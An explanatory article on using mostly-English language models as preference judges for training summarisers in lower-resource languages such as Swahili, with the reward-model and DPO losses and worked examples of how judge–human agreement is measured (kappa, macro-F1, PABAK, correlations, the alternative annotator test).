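# English-oriented language models as preference judges for non-English text, and how their agreement with human raters is measured

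## How a model's choice between two summaries becomes training feedback

A large language model can judge other models' writing. A developer shows it an article and two summaries, asks which summary is better, and records the answer. Many thousands of these answers can replace human ratings when the developer trains a summarising model, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Researchers developed the method on English text, using judges trained mostly on English. Developers now also use model judges for languages such as Nepali and Yorùbá, which have far less training text and far fewer people to hire as raters. Whether the method works in these languages depends on how often the judge picks the summary that a reader of the language would have picked.

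### One article through the pipeline

A developer might run a summariser twice on a Swahili news article about a hospital that is closing its maternity ward for repairs. The summariser is a language model already trained on articles with human-written summaries, a stage usually called supervised fine-tuning. It picks its words partly at random, so the two runs give different summaries. Summary 1 could be a little clumsy but accurate, while summary 2 is in smoother Swahili but wrongly states that the whole hospital is closing.

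The judge receives the article and both summaries, with an instruction to choose between them. The developer then stores the article, the preferred summary and the rejected one as a preference pair. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described the same procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, except that people made the choices.

One pair teaches a model very little. The developer repeats the exercise over thousands of articles and then trains a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned summariser with one extra layer at the end, which turns an article and a summary into a single number, the reward. The pairs contain choices and no numbers, so training needs an assumption that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form:

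$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the article, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the summaries, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give summary 1 a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference counts: adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing. (Stiennon and colleagues therefore fixed the zero point by hand, at the average reward of the human-written summaries in their data.)

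Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred summary, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all pairs. If the reward model puts summary 1 ahead by 1, the hospital pair adds 0.31 to the sum behind that average. If it puts summary 2 ahead by 1, the pair adds 1.31, and the next training step shifts the rewards towards the judge's choice. Had the judge fallen for the smoother summary, the same arithmetic would run with the labels swapped. The loss contains the judge's choice and no separate term for whether the hospital closed.

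In the last stage the summariser writes summaries of fresh articles, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Unchecked, the summariser can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

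where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the summary under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ its probability under the fine-tuned model from which training began, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the summaries close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training, and it also discourages the summariser from settling on a single style. It matters a good deal. When the team optimised hard against an early reward model, human raters liked the summaries better at first and then worse, until a higher predicted reward went with a lower human preference. And that reward model had learned from human choices.

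Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the summariser on the same pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. It replaces the reward in the loss above with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the summariser's new probability for a summary to its old one. Training raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one.

### From human raters to a model judge

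Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI worked only in English. They filtered Reddit posts down to 123,169, each with a short summary by its poster, and hired contractors to compare summaries in pairs. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. Human raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only with supervised learning. Some of the gain came from the human-feedback models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for these models by about 5 percentage points.

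The training set took thousands of hours to label. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback on their work. They wanted to avoid repeating an earlier project, which had produced summaries that its raters thought were good but its researchers thought were poor. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

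Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) asked in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* whether a model could replace human raters. An earlier system had combined human and AI preferences, but nobody had compared the two kinds of feedback directly. As the judge, they used the large version of PaLM 2, which Google had tuned to follow instructions generally rather than to judge summaries.

Lee and colleagues gave the judge model a prompt containing instructions, the post, the two summaries and a closing line, "Preferred Summary=", after which the natural next token (a word or piece of a word) is "1" or "2". A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The researchers applied the softmax function to the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" to get two probabilities that added up to one. Under the prompt that worked best, the judge first wrote a comparison of the two summaries, and the researchers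 added this text to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

They then swapped the summaries and ran the judge again, because its choice depended partly on which summary came first. In the hospital example, the judge might give summary 1 a probability of 0.8 in the original order and 0.4 in the reversed one. The average is 0.6 for summary 1 and 0.4 for summary 2, and this is the pair's soft label. With $p$ for the label of summary 1 and $\Delta$ for its lead in reward, the loss on the pair becomes

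$$-\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. For a label of 0.6 that is a lead of about 0.4. A hard label (1 for the winner, 0 for the loser) has no such resting point, and training on it goes on widening the gap. Soft labels thus let a nearly even verdict count for less, which is helpful so long as the judge's probabilities really are closer to even on the pairs it gets wrong. In a language that the judge reads badly, that is a large assumption.

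In the main test, human evaluators ranked summaries from three models: one with supervised training only, one trained further on human feedback, and one trained further on AI feedback.

| Comparison | Preferred by human evaluators | After correction for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over supervised only | 71% | 59% |
| Human feedback over supervised only | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 47% |

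The gap between 71% and 73% was not statistically significant. Correcting for length removes more than half of each feedback-trained model's margin over the supervised model, because their summaries were about a fifth longer. The correction hardly changes the comparison between the two kinds of feedback, and people remember the paper for finding that they performed about equally.

Lee and colleagues also checked the judge against human choices from the earlier OpenAI data. It agreed with the human rater on 78% of pairs, which they compared with the 73–77% agreement among people that Stiennon and colleagues had reported. The comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because for summaries they had kept only the pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, and those are presumably easier.

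Both studies are now dated. PaLM 2 has long been superseded, and surveys of the field routinely cover RLAIF. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) presents it as an existing family of methods for avoiding the cost of human annotation, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also attributes the large body of research on model judges to the price of preference data. The summarization result still deserves attention because the experiment included a human-feedback control and a final human evaluation, though all of it was in English.

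### English-oriented models and lower-resource languages

An English-oriented model is one that its developers trained, tuned and tested mostly on English, though it can read and write other languages to some degree. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is the usual example because Meta published the language breakdown of its pre-training data. According to the table reproduced in *MEXA* (2024), 89.70% of that data was in English and 0.07% was in Ukrainian. Part of the remainder is computer code, which the language detector could not assign to a language. English makes up a much smaller share of the web. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) found that 43% of a sample of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was in English.

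Few developers have been so open since. For Llama 3.1, Meta reported a broad split of 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text but, as *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes, no shares for individual languages. Takase and Honda tried to estimate the missing shares by having each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the languages. They estimated that English makes up about 92% of the training data for Llama 3.1, 75% for Gemma 3 and 73% for Qwen 3, whose second language is Chinese at 23%. On Llama 2, where the true figures are known, the method ranked the languages roughly correctly (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80). This tests only the order of the languages, not the size of their shares, so the percentages are best treated as rough. Lee and colleagues' judge was very likely English-oriented too, since *All Languages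 Matter* (2023) guesses at 70% English for PaLM 2, though it calls the figure an approximation.

A lower-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training models. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts the world's languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0, with almost nothing in digital form, has 2,191, or 88% of the total. Indonesian, Hebrew and Ukrainian are in class 3, whose languages have a strong web presence but too little labelled data. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's resources. Swahili has 18 million speakers by the paper's count but is in class 2.

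The cutoff for calling a language "low-resource" is a choice, and it affects what a study can claim. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of model judges outside English, counts classes 0 to 3 as low-resource. By that definition, 19 of its 33 papers include at least one low-resource language, but without class 3 the number is 13. A good result for Indonesian is therefore weak evidence about Yorùbá, even if both papers have "low-resource" in the title. The survey also acknowledges that the classes predate current models.

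### Why the English result does not settle the question elsewhere

AI feedback is attractive for these languages partly because it is cheaper than human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimate that one preference label costs $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a model, at 2023 prices and excluding the cost of training the raters. At those rates, labels for a dataset the size of the one Stiennon and colleagues released would cost about $43,000 from people and $3,900 from a model. Finding enough people who read the language well, training them and keeping them at the work for thousands of hours may be a bigger obstacle than money. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, call the cost of preference data a bottleneck "especially in low-resource and expert domains".

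But the English experiment tested a judge on the language it knew best. The detailed prompt even defined a coherent summary as one that is easy to understand and "free of English errors". A developer can easily rewrite that line for Swahili, but improving the judge's command of Swahili is harder. On grade-school mathematics problems, which Takase and Honda used because the content is the same in every language, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) scored 78.8% in English and 54.8% in Swahili. Larger and newer models do better, and the gap was smaller for Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), which scored 96.0% in English and 84.4% in Swahili. Judging a summary is a different task from solving a math problem, though. A model could know enough Swahili to notice that a summary names the wrong building as closed and still miss clumsy grammar, or it could reward fluent phrasing because it has lost track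 of the facts. A developer can't tell from the English result which of these to expect.

Lee and colleagues could report 78% agreement because Stiennon and colleagues had already paid people to compare tens of thousands of English summaries. A developer turns to AI feedback in Swahili because no such collection exists, but that also leaves no human choices to check the judge against. Mistakes in the judge's labels would pass into the reward model, and the summariser would learn to repeat them.

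Many researchers appear to skip this check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* surveys 33 papers on judges that evaluate text. It leaves out judges that produce training labels, but the difficulty is the same. Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. Sometimes that language was English. One team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but tested it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no comparison, and three of those used their judges on lower-resource languages. The survey recommends having people label a representative sample in the target language and reporting how far the judge agrees with them, which costs far less than labelling a whole training set.

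## How agreement between a judge and human raters is calculated

A developer who wants to check a judge on Swahili news can pay a Swahili reader to compare a sample of summary pairs, then give the same pairs to the judge. With 200 pairs, the result might look like this:

| | Judge chooses A | Judge chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chooses A | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Human chooses B | 40 | 50 | 90 |
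| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Most statistics that researchers report for a judge reduce these four cells to one number, and different statistics can give very different impressions of the same judge.

### Raw agreement, kappa and F1

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the human and the judge made the same choice, here (80 + 50)/200, or 65%. Another 200 pairs would give a slightly different figure. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ items, the usual 95% confidence interval is $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Here the margin is 6.6 points either way, giving a range of roughly 58% to 72%. Halving that margin would take 800 pairs. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, James (2026) recommends always reporting the interval, because the percentage alone looks more precise than it is.

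Two people tossing coins would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $P_o$, with the agreement $P_e$ that human and judge would reach if each kept choosing A as often as before but their choices had nothing to do with each other. The human chose A on 55% of pairs and the judge on 60%, so by chance both would choose A on 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of pairs and both B on 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%. Chance agreement is therefore 51%, and

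$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.65 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.29$$

The judge's agreement with the human raters is 29% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Treating the 51% as fixed gives a confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.42. A widely used scale from 1977 labels values near 0.29 "fair", though James notes that its thresholds are not universally accepted.

Coding A as 1 and B as 0 gives two columns of numbers, and their correlation is

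$$\frac{80 \times 50 - 30 \times 40}{\sqrt{110 \times 90 \times 120 \times 80}} \approx 0.29$$

The correlation matches kappa here because the judge chose A about as often as the human did. If the judge had chosen A far more often than the human, the correlation would be higher than kappa.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, with equal weight given to each, so it is useful when a rare label matters as much as a common one. For label A, precision is the share of the judge's A choices that the human also made (80 of 120), and recall is the share of the human's A choices that the judge also made (80 of 110). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.70 for A and 0.59 for B, so macro-F1 is 0.64. Macro-F1 doesn't correct for chance, and a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.5 on this sample, so 0.64 is only about 0.14 better than guessing.

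### When one label dominates

Suppose instead that A always comes from a new summariser and B from an old one, and the reader prefers A on 180 of the 200 pairs. The judge also chooses A 180 times. Both choose A on 164 pairs and B on 4, so raw agreement is 84%, much higher than before. But chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa falls to 0.11. A program that printed "A" every time without reading anything would reach 90% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.

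| Measure | First sample (55% A) | Lopsided sample (90% A) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 65% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| PABAK | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Real data can be even more lopsided. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had judges assess the same answers in six languages. One judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was 0.09. Another judge gave the same verdict every time, which left alpha undefined.

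A low kappa on lopsided data doesn't prove that the judge is bad, either. When one label is rare, a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore omits kappa and reports the last two measures in the table, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two labels, which makes it $2P_o - 1$. AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as one label becomes more common. Both are high on the lopsided sample, although the judge found only 4 of the 20 pairs on which the reader preferred the old summariser. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the judge's hit rates on the two labels instead. Here they are 91% and 20%, and their average of 56% reflects this judge's performance much more accurately.

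When raters compare two summaries, kappa also depends on how the letters A and B are assigned, which is arbitrary. If the developer shuffled which summary was called A, half of the reader's choices would be A. Raw agreement would still be 84%, but kappa would rise from 0.11 to about 0.68, even though every verdict stayed the same. RewardBench, a collection of response pairs, always lists the preferred response first, so the human labels are constant and kappa is zero whatever the judge does. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) therefore shuffled the order, and their 21 judges then scored between 0.62 and 0.90. The drawback of shuffling is that, on the lopsided sample, a judge that recognised the new summariser's style and always voted for it would get a kappa of 0.80. Anyone reading a kappa for paired comparisons therefore needs to know how the letters were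 assigned.

Norman and colleagues also found that on MT-Bench, a set of English chatbot conversations, a raw agreement of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance correction probably explains only part of the gap, because 85% agreement with two equally common labels and no ties would give a kappa of 0.70. Their raw figures leave out the pairs that humans called ties, while their kappas apparently include them.

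### Several raters, scores and ties

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles more, provided that every item has the same number of ratings. For item $i$ with $n$ ratings, of which $n_{ij}$ chose label $j$, the agreement is the share of rater pairs that match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

If two of three readers choose A and one chooses B, one of the three pairs of readers agrees, so $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all items replaces $P_o$, and $P_e$ is calculated from all the labels pooled.

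Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement. If $D_o$ stands for how much the raters actually disagreed and $D_e$ for how much they would disagree by chance, then $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. It allows missing ratings, so a developer can use it with, for example, six Yorùbá readers who each rate only part of the sample. It also works for scores, where a 4 against a 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For two raters and unordered labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa, and on the 200 pairs both round to 0.29. James describes the two as equivalent in this case, which is slightly too strong because alpha pools the two raters' labels. Like Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are sensitive to unevenly distributed labels.

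Many studies have the judge score each summary, say from 1 to 5, and then correlate its scores with human ones. There are three common coefficients:

- Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations.
- Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ calculated on ranks, so it suits judges whose scale is stretched or bunched but in the right order.
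- Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs of summaries. In its simplest form it is the number of pairs that judge and human put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs.

When labels have only two values, Pearson, Spearman and the usual tie-corrected Kendall are equal, and for the 200 pairs all three are 0.29. On scores they can differ a good deal. One extreme point can inflate Pearson. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example in which adding a single outlier raises Pearson to 0.99, while Kendall is 0.82. All three coefficients also ignore a constant offset, so a judge that scores every summary one point too high can still correlate perfectly with the human rater. The offset would be a serious flaw in a report on how good the summaries are, but it does no harm when the scores are only used to choose between two of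 them.

Some papers report R-squared, the share of the variation in human scores that a straight-line fit to the judge's scores accounts for. With a single judge as the predictor, R-squared is the square of Pearson's correlation. An R-squared of 0.19 means a correlation of √0.19, or 0.44, assuming the correlation is positive, since squaring loses the sign. With two equally common labels, the same correlation would mean 72% raw agreement. A reader who saw these three figures in different papers could easily think that one judge was better than another, although all three figures describe equally strong judges. For the 200 pairs, R-squared looks very low at 0.08.

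Ties are common and cause problems for all of these coefficients. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, collected ratings of English and Swedish answers on a three-point scale, and about 56% of the comparisons between human ratings on the English tasks were ties. If a judge gives everything the same score, the correlation is undefined. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports that GPT-4 did this when it gave full marks for factual consistency to every summary from one system. Researchers often drop undefined values from an average, and Deutsch and colleagues showed that a metric can get a higher average as a result by giving tied scores in difficult cases.

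Their alternative is pairwise accuracy with ties. With $C$ pairs in the same order for human and judge, $D$ in opposite orders, $T_h$ tied only for the human, $T_m$ tied only for the judge and $T_{hm}$ tied for both, it is

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

In one example, the human scores for six texts are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with different scores for the four texts that the human scored equally. The usual Kendall coefficient is nearly the same for both metrics (0.78 and 0.77), but pairwise accuracy is 93% for the first and 60% for the second.

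A judge that produces fine-grained scores almost never gives two outputs the same score, so Deutsch and colleagues count differences below a threshold as ties and choose the threshold that maximises accuracy. This can make a judge look more accurate than it is. If every human score on a task is the same, a large enough threshold turns all the judge's differences into ties and gives perfect accuracy. Doostmohammadi and colleagues therefore set one threshold for each metric across all tasks.

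### The human ceiling

So far we have treated the reader's choice as correct, but readers skim, misunderstand instructions and get tired. If the Swahili reader picks the worse summary 20% of the time, a flawless judge would agree with the reader on only 80% of pairs. This 80% is the human ceiling. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that nobody can tell whether a score is good or poor without knowing the ceiling.

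The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how often the judge is right. Let $q$ be that probability, and suppose that the judge's mistakes are independent of the reader's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.65 = 0.8q + 0.2(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{0.65 - 0.2}{0.6} = 0.75$$

So 65% agreement implies that the judge is right 75% of the time. The correction also increases the sampling error from 6.6 points to 11.

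Independence is a strong assumption, though. The reader is wrong on 40 of the 200 pairs. The judge is right on 85% of pairs if it shares none of those mistakes, 75% if it shares 10, as independence predicts, 65% if it shares 20, and 45% if it shares all 40. Some overlap seems likely, because people and models both make more mistakes when two summaries are nearly equal, and both can prefer a smoothly written summary that contains a factual error, so 75% is probably optimistic.

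Agreement between human raters can be used to estimate how often they err. If two raters each err independently on 20% of pairs, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. By the same formula, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers on English summaries implies that each erred on about 16% of pairs, so a judge that never erred would agree with any one of them about 84% of the time.

A judge can agree with a human more often than a second human does, because both humans make mistakes. This doesn't necessarily mean the judge has gone wrong, and James passes on a warning against treating human agreement as a hard limit. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages* (2021) tested ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Its average correlation with human ratings of focus in eight languages was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for human performance.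 Since ROUGE-1 only counts shared words, its higher figure probably reflects noise in individual ratings more than the quality of the metric.

The choice of human reference can change the result even more. If the judge is right on 75% of pairs and three readers each err independently on 20%, the judge agrees with any given reader on 65% of pairs, with the majority of the three on 70%, and with at least one of them on 87%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a wider spread in one medical study, where a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

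All of this assumes that one summary really is better. When readers have different tastes, a reader who disagrees with the others hasn't made a mistake. In the data that Omar and colleagues used, human raters reached an alpha of 0.60 on SummEval, a set of ratings of English news summaries, but only 0.28 on MultiPref, a set of preferences between model answers. A kappa of 0.29 for a judge would be poor compared with the agreement among SummEval raters, but about normal compared with that among MultiPref raters.

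### Could the judge replace one of the raters?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a yes-or-no test. It needs at least three human raters and, by their estimate, between 50 and 100 items. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or the omitted rater is closer to the remaining raters.

In the Swahili example, the developer hires two more readers for the same 200 pairs. The judge and the first reader agree on 130 pairs, so they match the other two readers equally well on those. If each reader errs on 20% of pairs and the judge on 25%, all independently, the other two readers are expected to both side with the first reader on about 27 of the remaining 70 pairs, both side with the judge on about 21, and split on about 22. The judge therefore matches the other two readers at least as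 well as the first reader does on 130 + 22 + 21 = 173 pairs, or 86.5%. The first reader matches them at least as well as the judge does on 130 + 22 + 27 = 179 pairs, or 89.5%.

Calderon and colleagues then allow the judge a handicap, $\varepsilon$, because a model is cheaper than a person. With $\rho^f_j$ for the judge's percentage against rater $j$ and $\rho^h_j$ for the rater's, the judge beats rater $j$ if a paired t-test rejects the hypothesis

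$$H_{0j}: \rho^f_j \le \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The developer repeats the comparison for each rater, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the raters (two, if there are three).

In the example, the judge is 3 points behind the human raters. At a handicap of 0.1 it narrowly passes ($t$ = −2.0, $p$ = 0.02), and at 0.05 it fails. So a judge with 65% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.29 can qualify as a replacement for a human rater, partly because the humans in the example are only slightly better. A pass means that the judge is not much worse than these particular raters, given the handicap, but both may still be poor.

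Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 as judges. With a plain prompt, none passed on SummEval or MT-Bench, even with the expert handicap. Two passed on SummEval when the prompt included four worked examples.

The original test requires the same raters to label every item, which is difficult where raters are scarce. Omar and colleagues propose a version without this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by no more than 10%. Across 20 datasets, newer judges passed in 35.3% of cases, or 47.3% with each judge's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough, although tasks with only two possible labels require more. At the 2023 price of $0.67 per human label, three labels each for 100 pairs would cost about $200.

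Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement among the human raters (alpha) is below 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. If the raters can't agree, the developer has to fix their instructions or recruitment before testing any judge.

### Item level, system level and consistency across languages

The figures calculated on the 200 pairs all measure item-level agreement, or agreement on individual comparisons. Many papers instead report system-level agreement, which measures whether the judge and humans rank whole summarisers in the same order. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of Indian languages, collected 21,690 comparisons from human annotators and a GPT-4 judge and converted the preferences into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The same comparisons can therefore give both an item-level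 and a system-level figure, and the system-level figure is often much higher.

A judge can rank two systems correctly despite many wrong verdicts, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose summariser X is better than summariser Y on 600 of 1,000 articles. A judge that is right 75% of the time chooses X on about 450 of those 600 and wrongly chooses it on about 100 of the other 400. X wins by roughly 550 to 450, a margin that chance would almost never reverse, even though about 250 of the verdicts are wrong. The mistakes don't cancel out if they consistently favour one system, for example if Y writes longer summaries and the judge favours longer text. System-level correlations also have very few data points, one per system. The translation data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed had 13 to 15 systems for each language pair.

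A judge's consistency with itself across languages is a separate measure that requires no human raters. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges the same content in several languages, treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* surveyed 33 papers and found two, including Fu and Liu's, that checked a judge mainly by its consistency.

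Consistency is easy to measure but is weak evidence of correctness, as Fu and Liu acknowledge. A judge that always picked the longer summary could be perfectly consistent. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), the basic judge was most consistent on a dataset where its accuracy was only 56%, and much less consistent on one where it reached 74%. Kappa is also distorted when one verdict is much more common than the others. Fu and Liu showed their judges only correct answers, so "correct" was by far the most common verdict on some tasks. One judge accepted 96.9% of answers to reading questions and had a kappa of 0.30, even though the kappa formula implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time.

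Inconsistency between languages can still be a useful warning of low accuracy. If a judge is right on 95% of English pairs and gives the same verdict on 72% of them after translation into Swahili, its accuracy in Swahili must be between 67% and 77%. This range holds only if the better summary in each pair is still the better one after translation. A human or machine translator may fix or introduce clumsy grammar, which is one of the things the judge is supposed to assess in Swahili.

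Preference training needs item-level agreement with people who read the target language, because the reward model learns from each pair separately. Ranking summarisers correctly doesn't make up for wrong labels, because both summaries in a pair usually come from the same summariser. Deutsch and colleagues likewise consider agreement on individual translations closer than system-level agreement to how metrics are used to improve translations.

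The comparison also has to be between summaries of the same article. Suppose a human scores two summaries of an easy article 4 and 5, and two summaries of a hard article 1 and 2. The judge scores the first pair 5 and 4, and the second pair 2 and 1. The correlation over all four summaries is 0.8, which is high, even though for both articles the judge prefers the summary the human scored lower.

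## What studies of non-English summaries found

Forde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization*, had GPT-4 and native speakers choose between the same pairs of summaries in English, Chinese and Indonesian. A judge in preference training does almost exactly this task, but the study was a small pilot that tested a 2023 model. Other studies cover more languages, but their judges scored one summary at a time, so their results are weaker evidence of which of two summaries a judge would choose.

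### The same pairs for GPT-4 and for human raters

For each language, native-speaking researchers chose five documents that someone had originally written in it. They looked for texts that models might find hard, such as stories, humour, recipes and older prose. Five native speakers and five models summarised each document. Ten summaries make 45 pairs, and the researchers collected five human ratings of every pair on four criteria:

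- whether the summary covers the key points well enough to replace the article ("self-contained")
- fluency
- accuracy
- which summary the rater would rather read.

This comes to 13,500 ratings across 15 documents. GPT-4 answered the same questions about the same pairs, with the instructions translated into the article's language. Like the raters, it could answer "Equally good".

Forde and colleagues then converted both sets of choices into Elo ratings, which give each summary a single number. In the standard version, all summaries start level and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. If summaries A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected chance of winning is

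$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the comparison, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is a fixed step size. An unexpected win earns more points than an expected one. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning (the paper gives 68%), and a lead of 400 means 91%. The formula for $E_A$ is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where one unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points. Summaries only exchange points with other summaries of the same article, so differences in difficulty between articles can't inflate the correlation, as they can when a judge scores each summary on its own.

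The first four rows of this table give the R-squared between GPT-4's Elo ratings and human Elo ratings. The last row compares human preference with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap.

| | English | Chinese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Fluency | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Preference | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Preference, ROUGE-1 instead of GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

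Preference is the closest of the four to a training label. Its R-squared values correspond to correlations of 0.57 in English, 0.73 in Chinese and 0.44 in Indonesian. As a rough estimate, if both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, two ratings with correlation $r$ put a random pair of summaries in the same order with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, which is 69% in English, 76% in Chinese and 64% in Indonesian. The Indonesian figure is lower than the 72% for two-valued labels because graded ratings include many pairs that are nearly tied. If a reward model were trained on the Indonesian choices, roughly one in three of its training labels would therefore be wrong by the raters' standard.

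GPT-4's ratings of summaries differed from human ratings by an average of 294 Elo points across all languages and criteria. If GPT-4 overrated one of two equally good summaries by that much and rated the other correctly, its ratings would imply that the first wins 84% of comparisons. The smallest average error was 136 points, for English fluency, and the largest was 383, for Indonesian fluency. These errors are harder to interpret than the correlations because they also depend on how widely the ratings are spread.

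ROUGE-1 predicted human preference better than GPT-4 did in English and Indonesian, but the comparison favored ROUGE. Forde and colleagues used the two human-written summaries of each document that their raters had ranked highest as references for ROUGE, while they gave GPT-4 only the article and the two summaries to compare. A developer who wants AI feedback in Indonesian doesn't have several human summaries of each article and a panel to pick the best, so this result is no reason to use ROUGE as the judge. It does show that the human ratings contained a good deal of predictable structure that GPT-4 missed.

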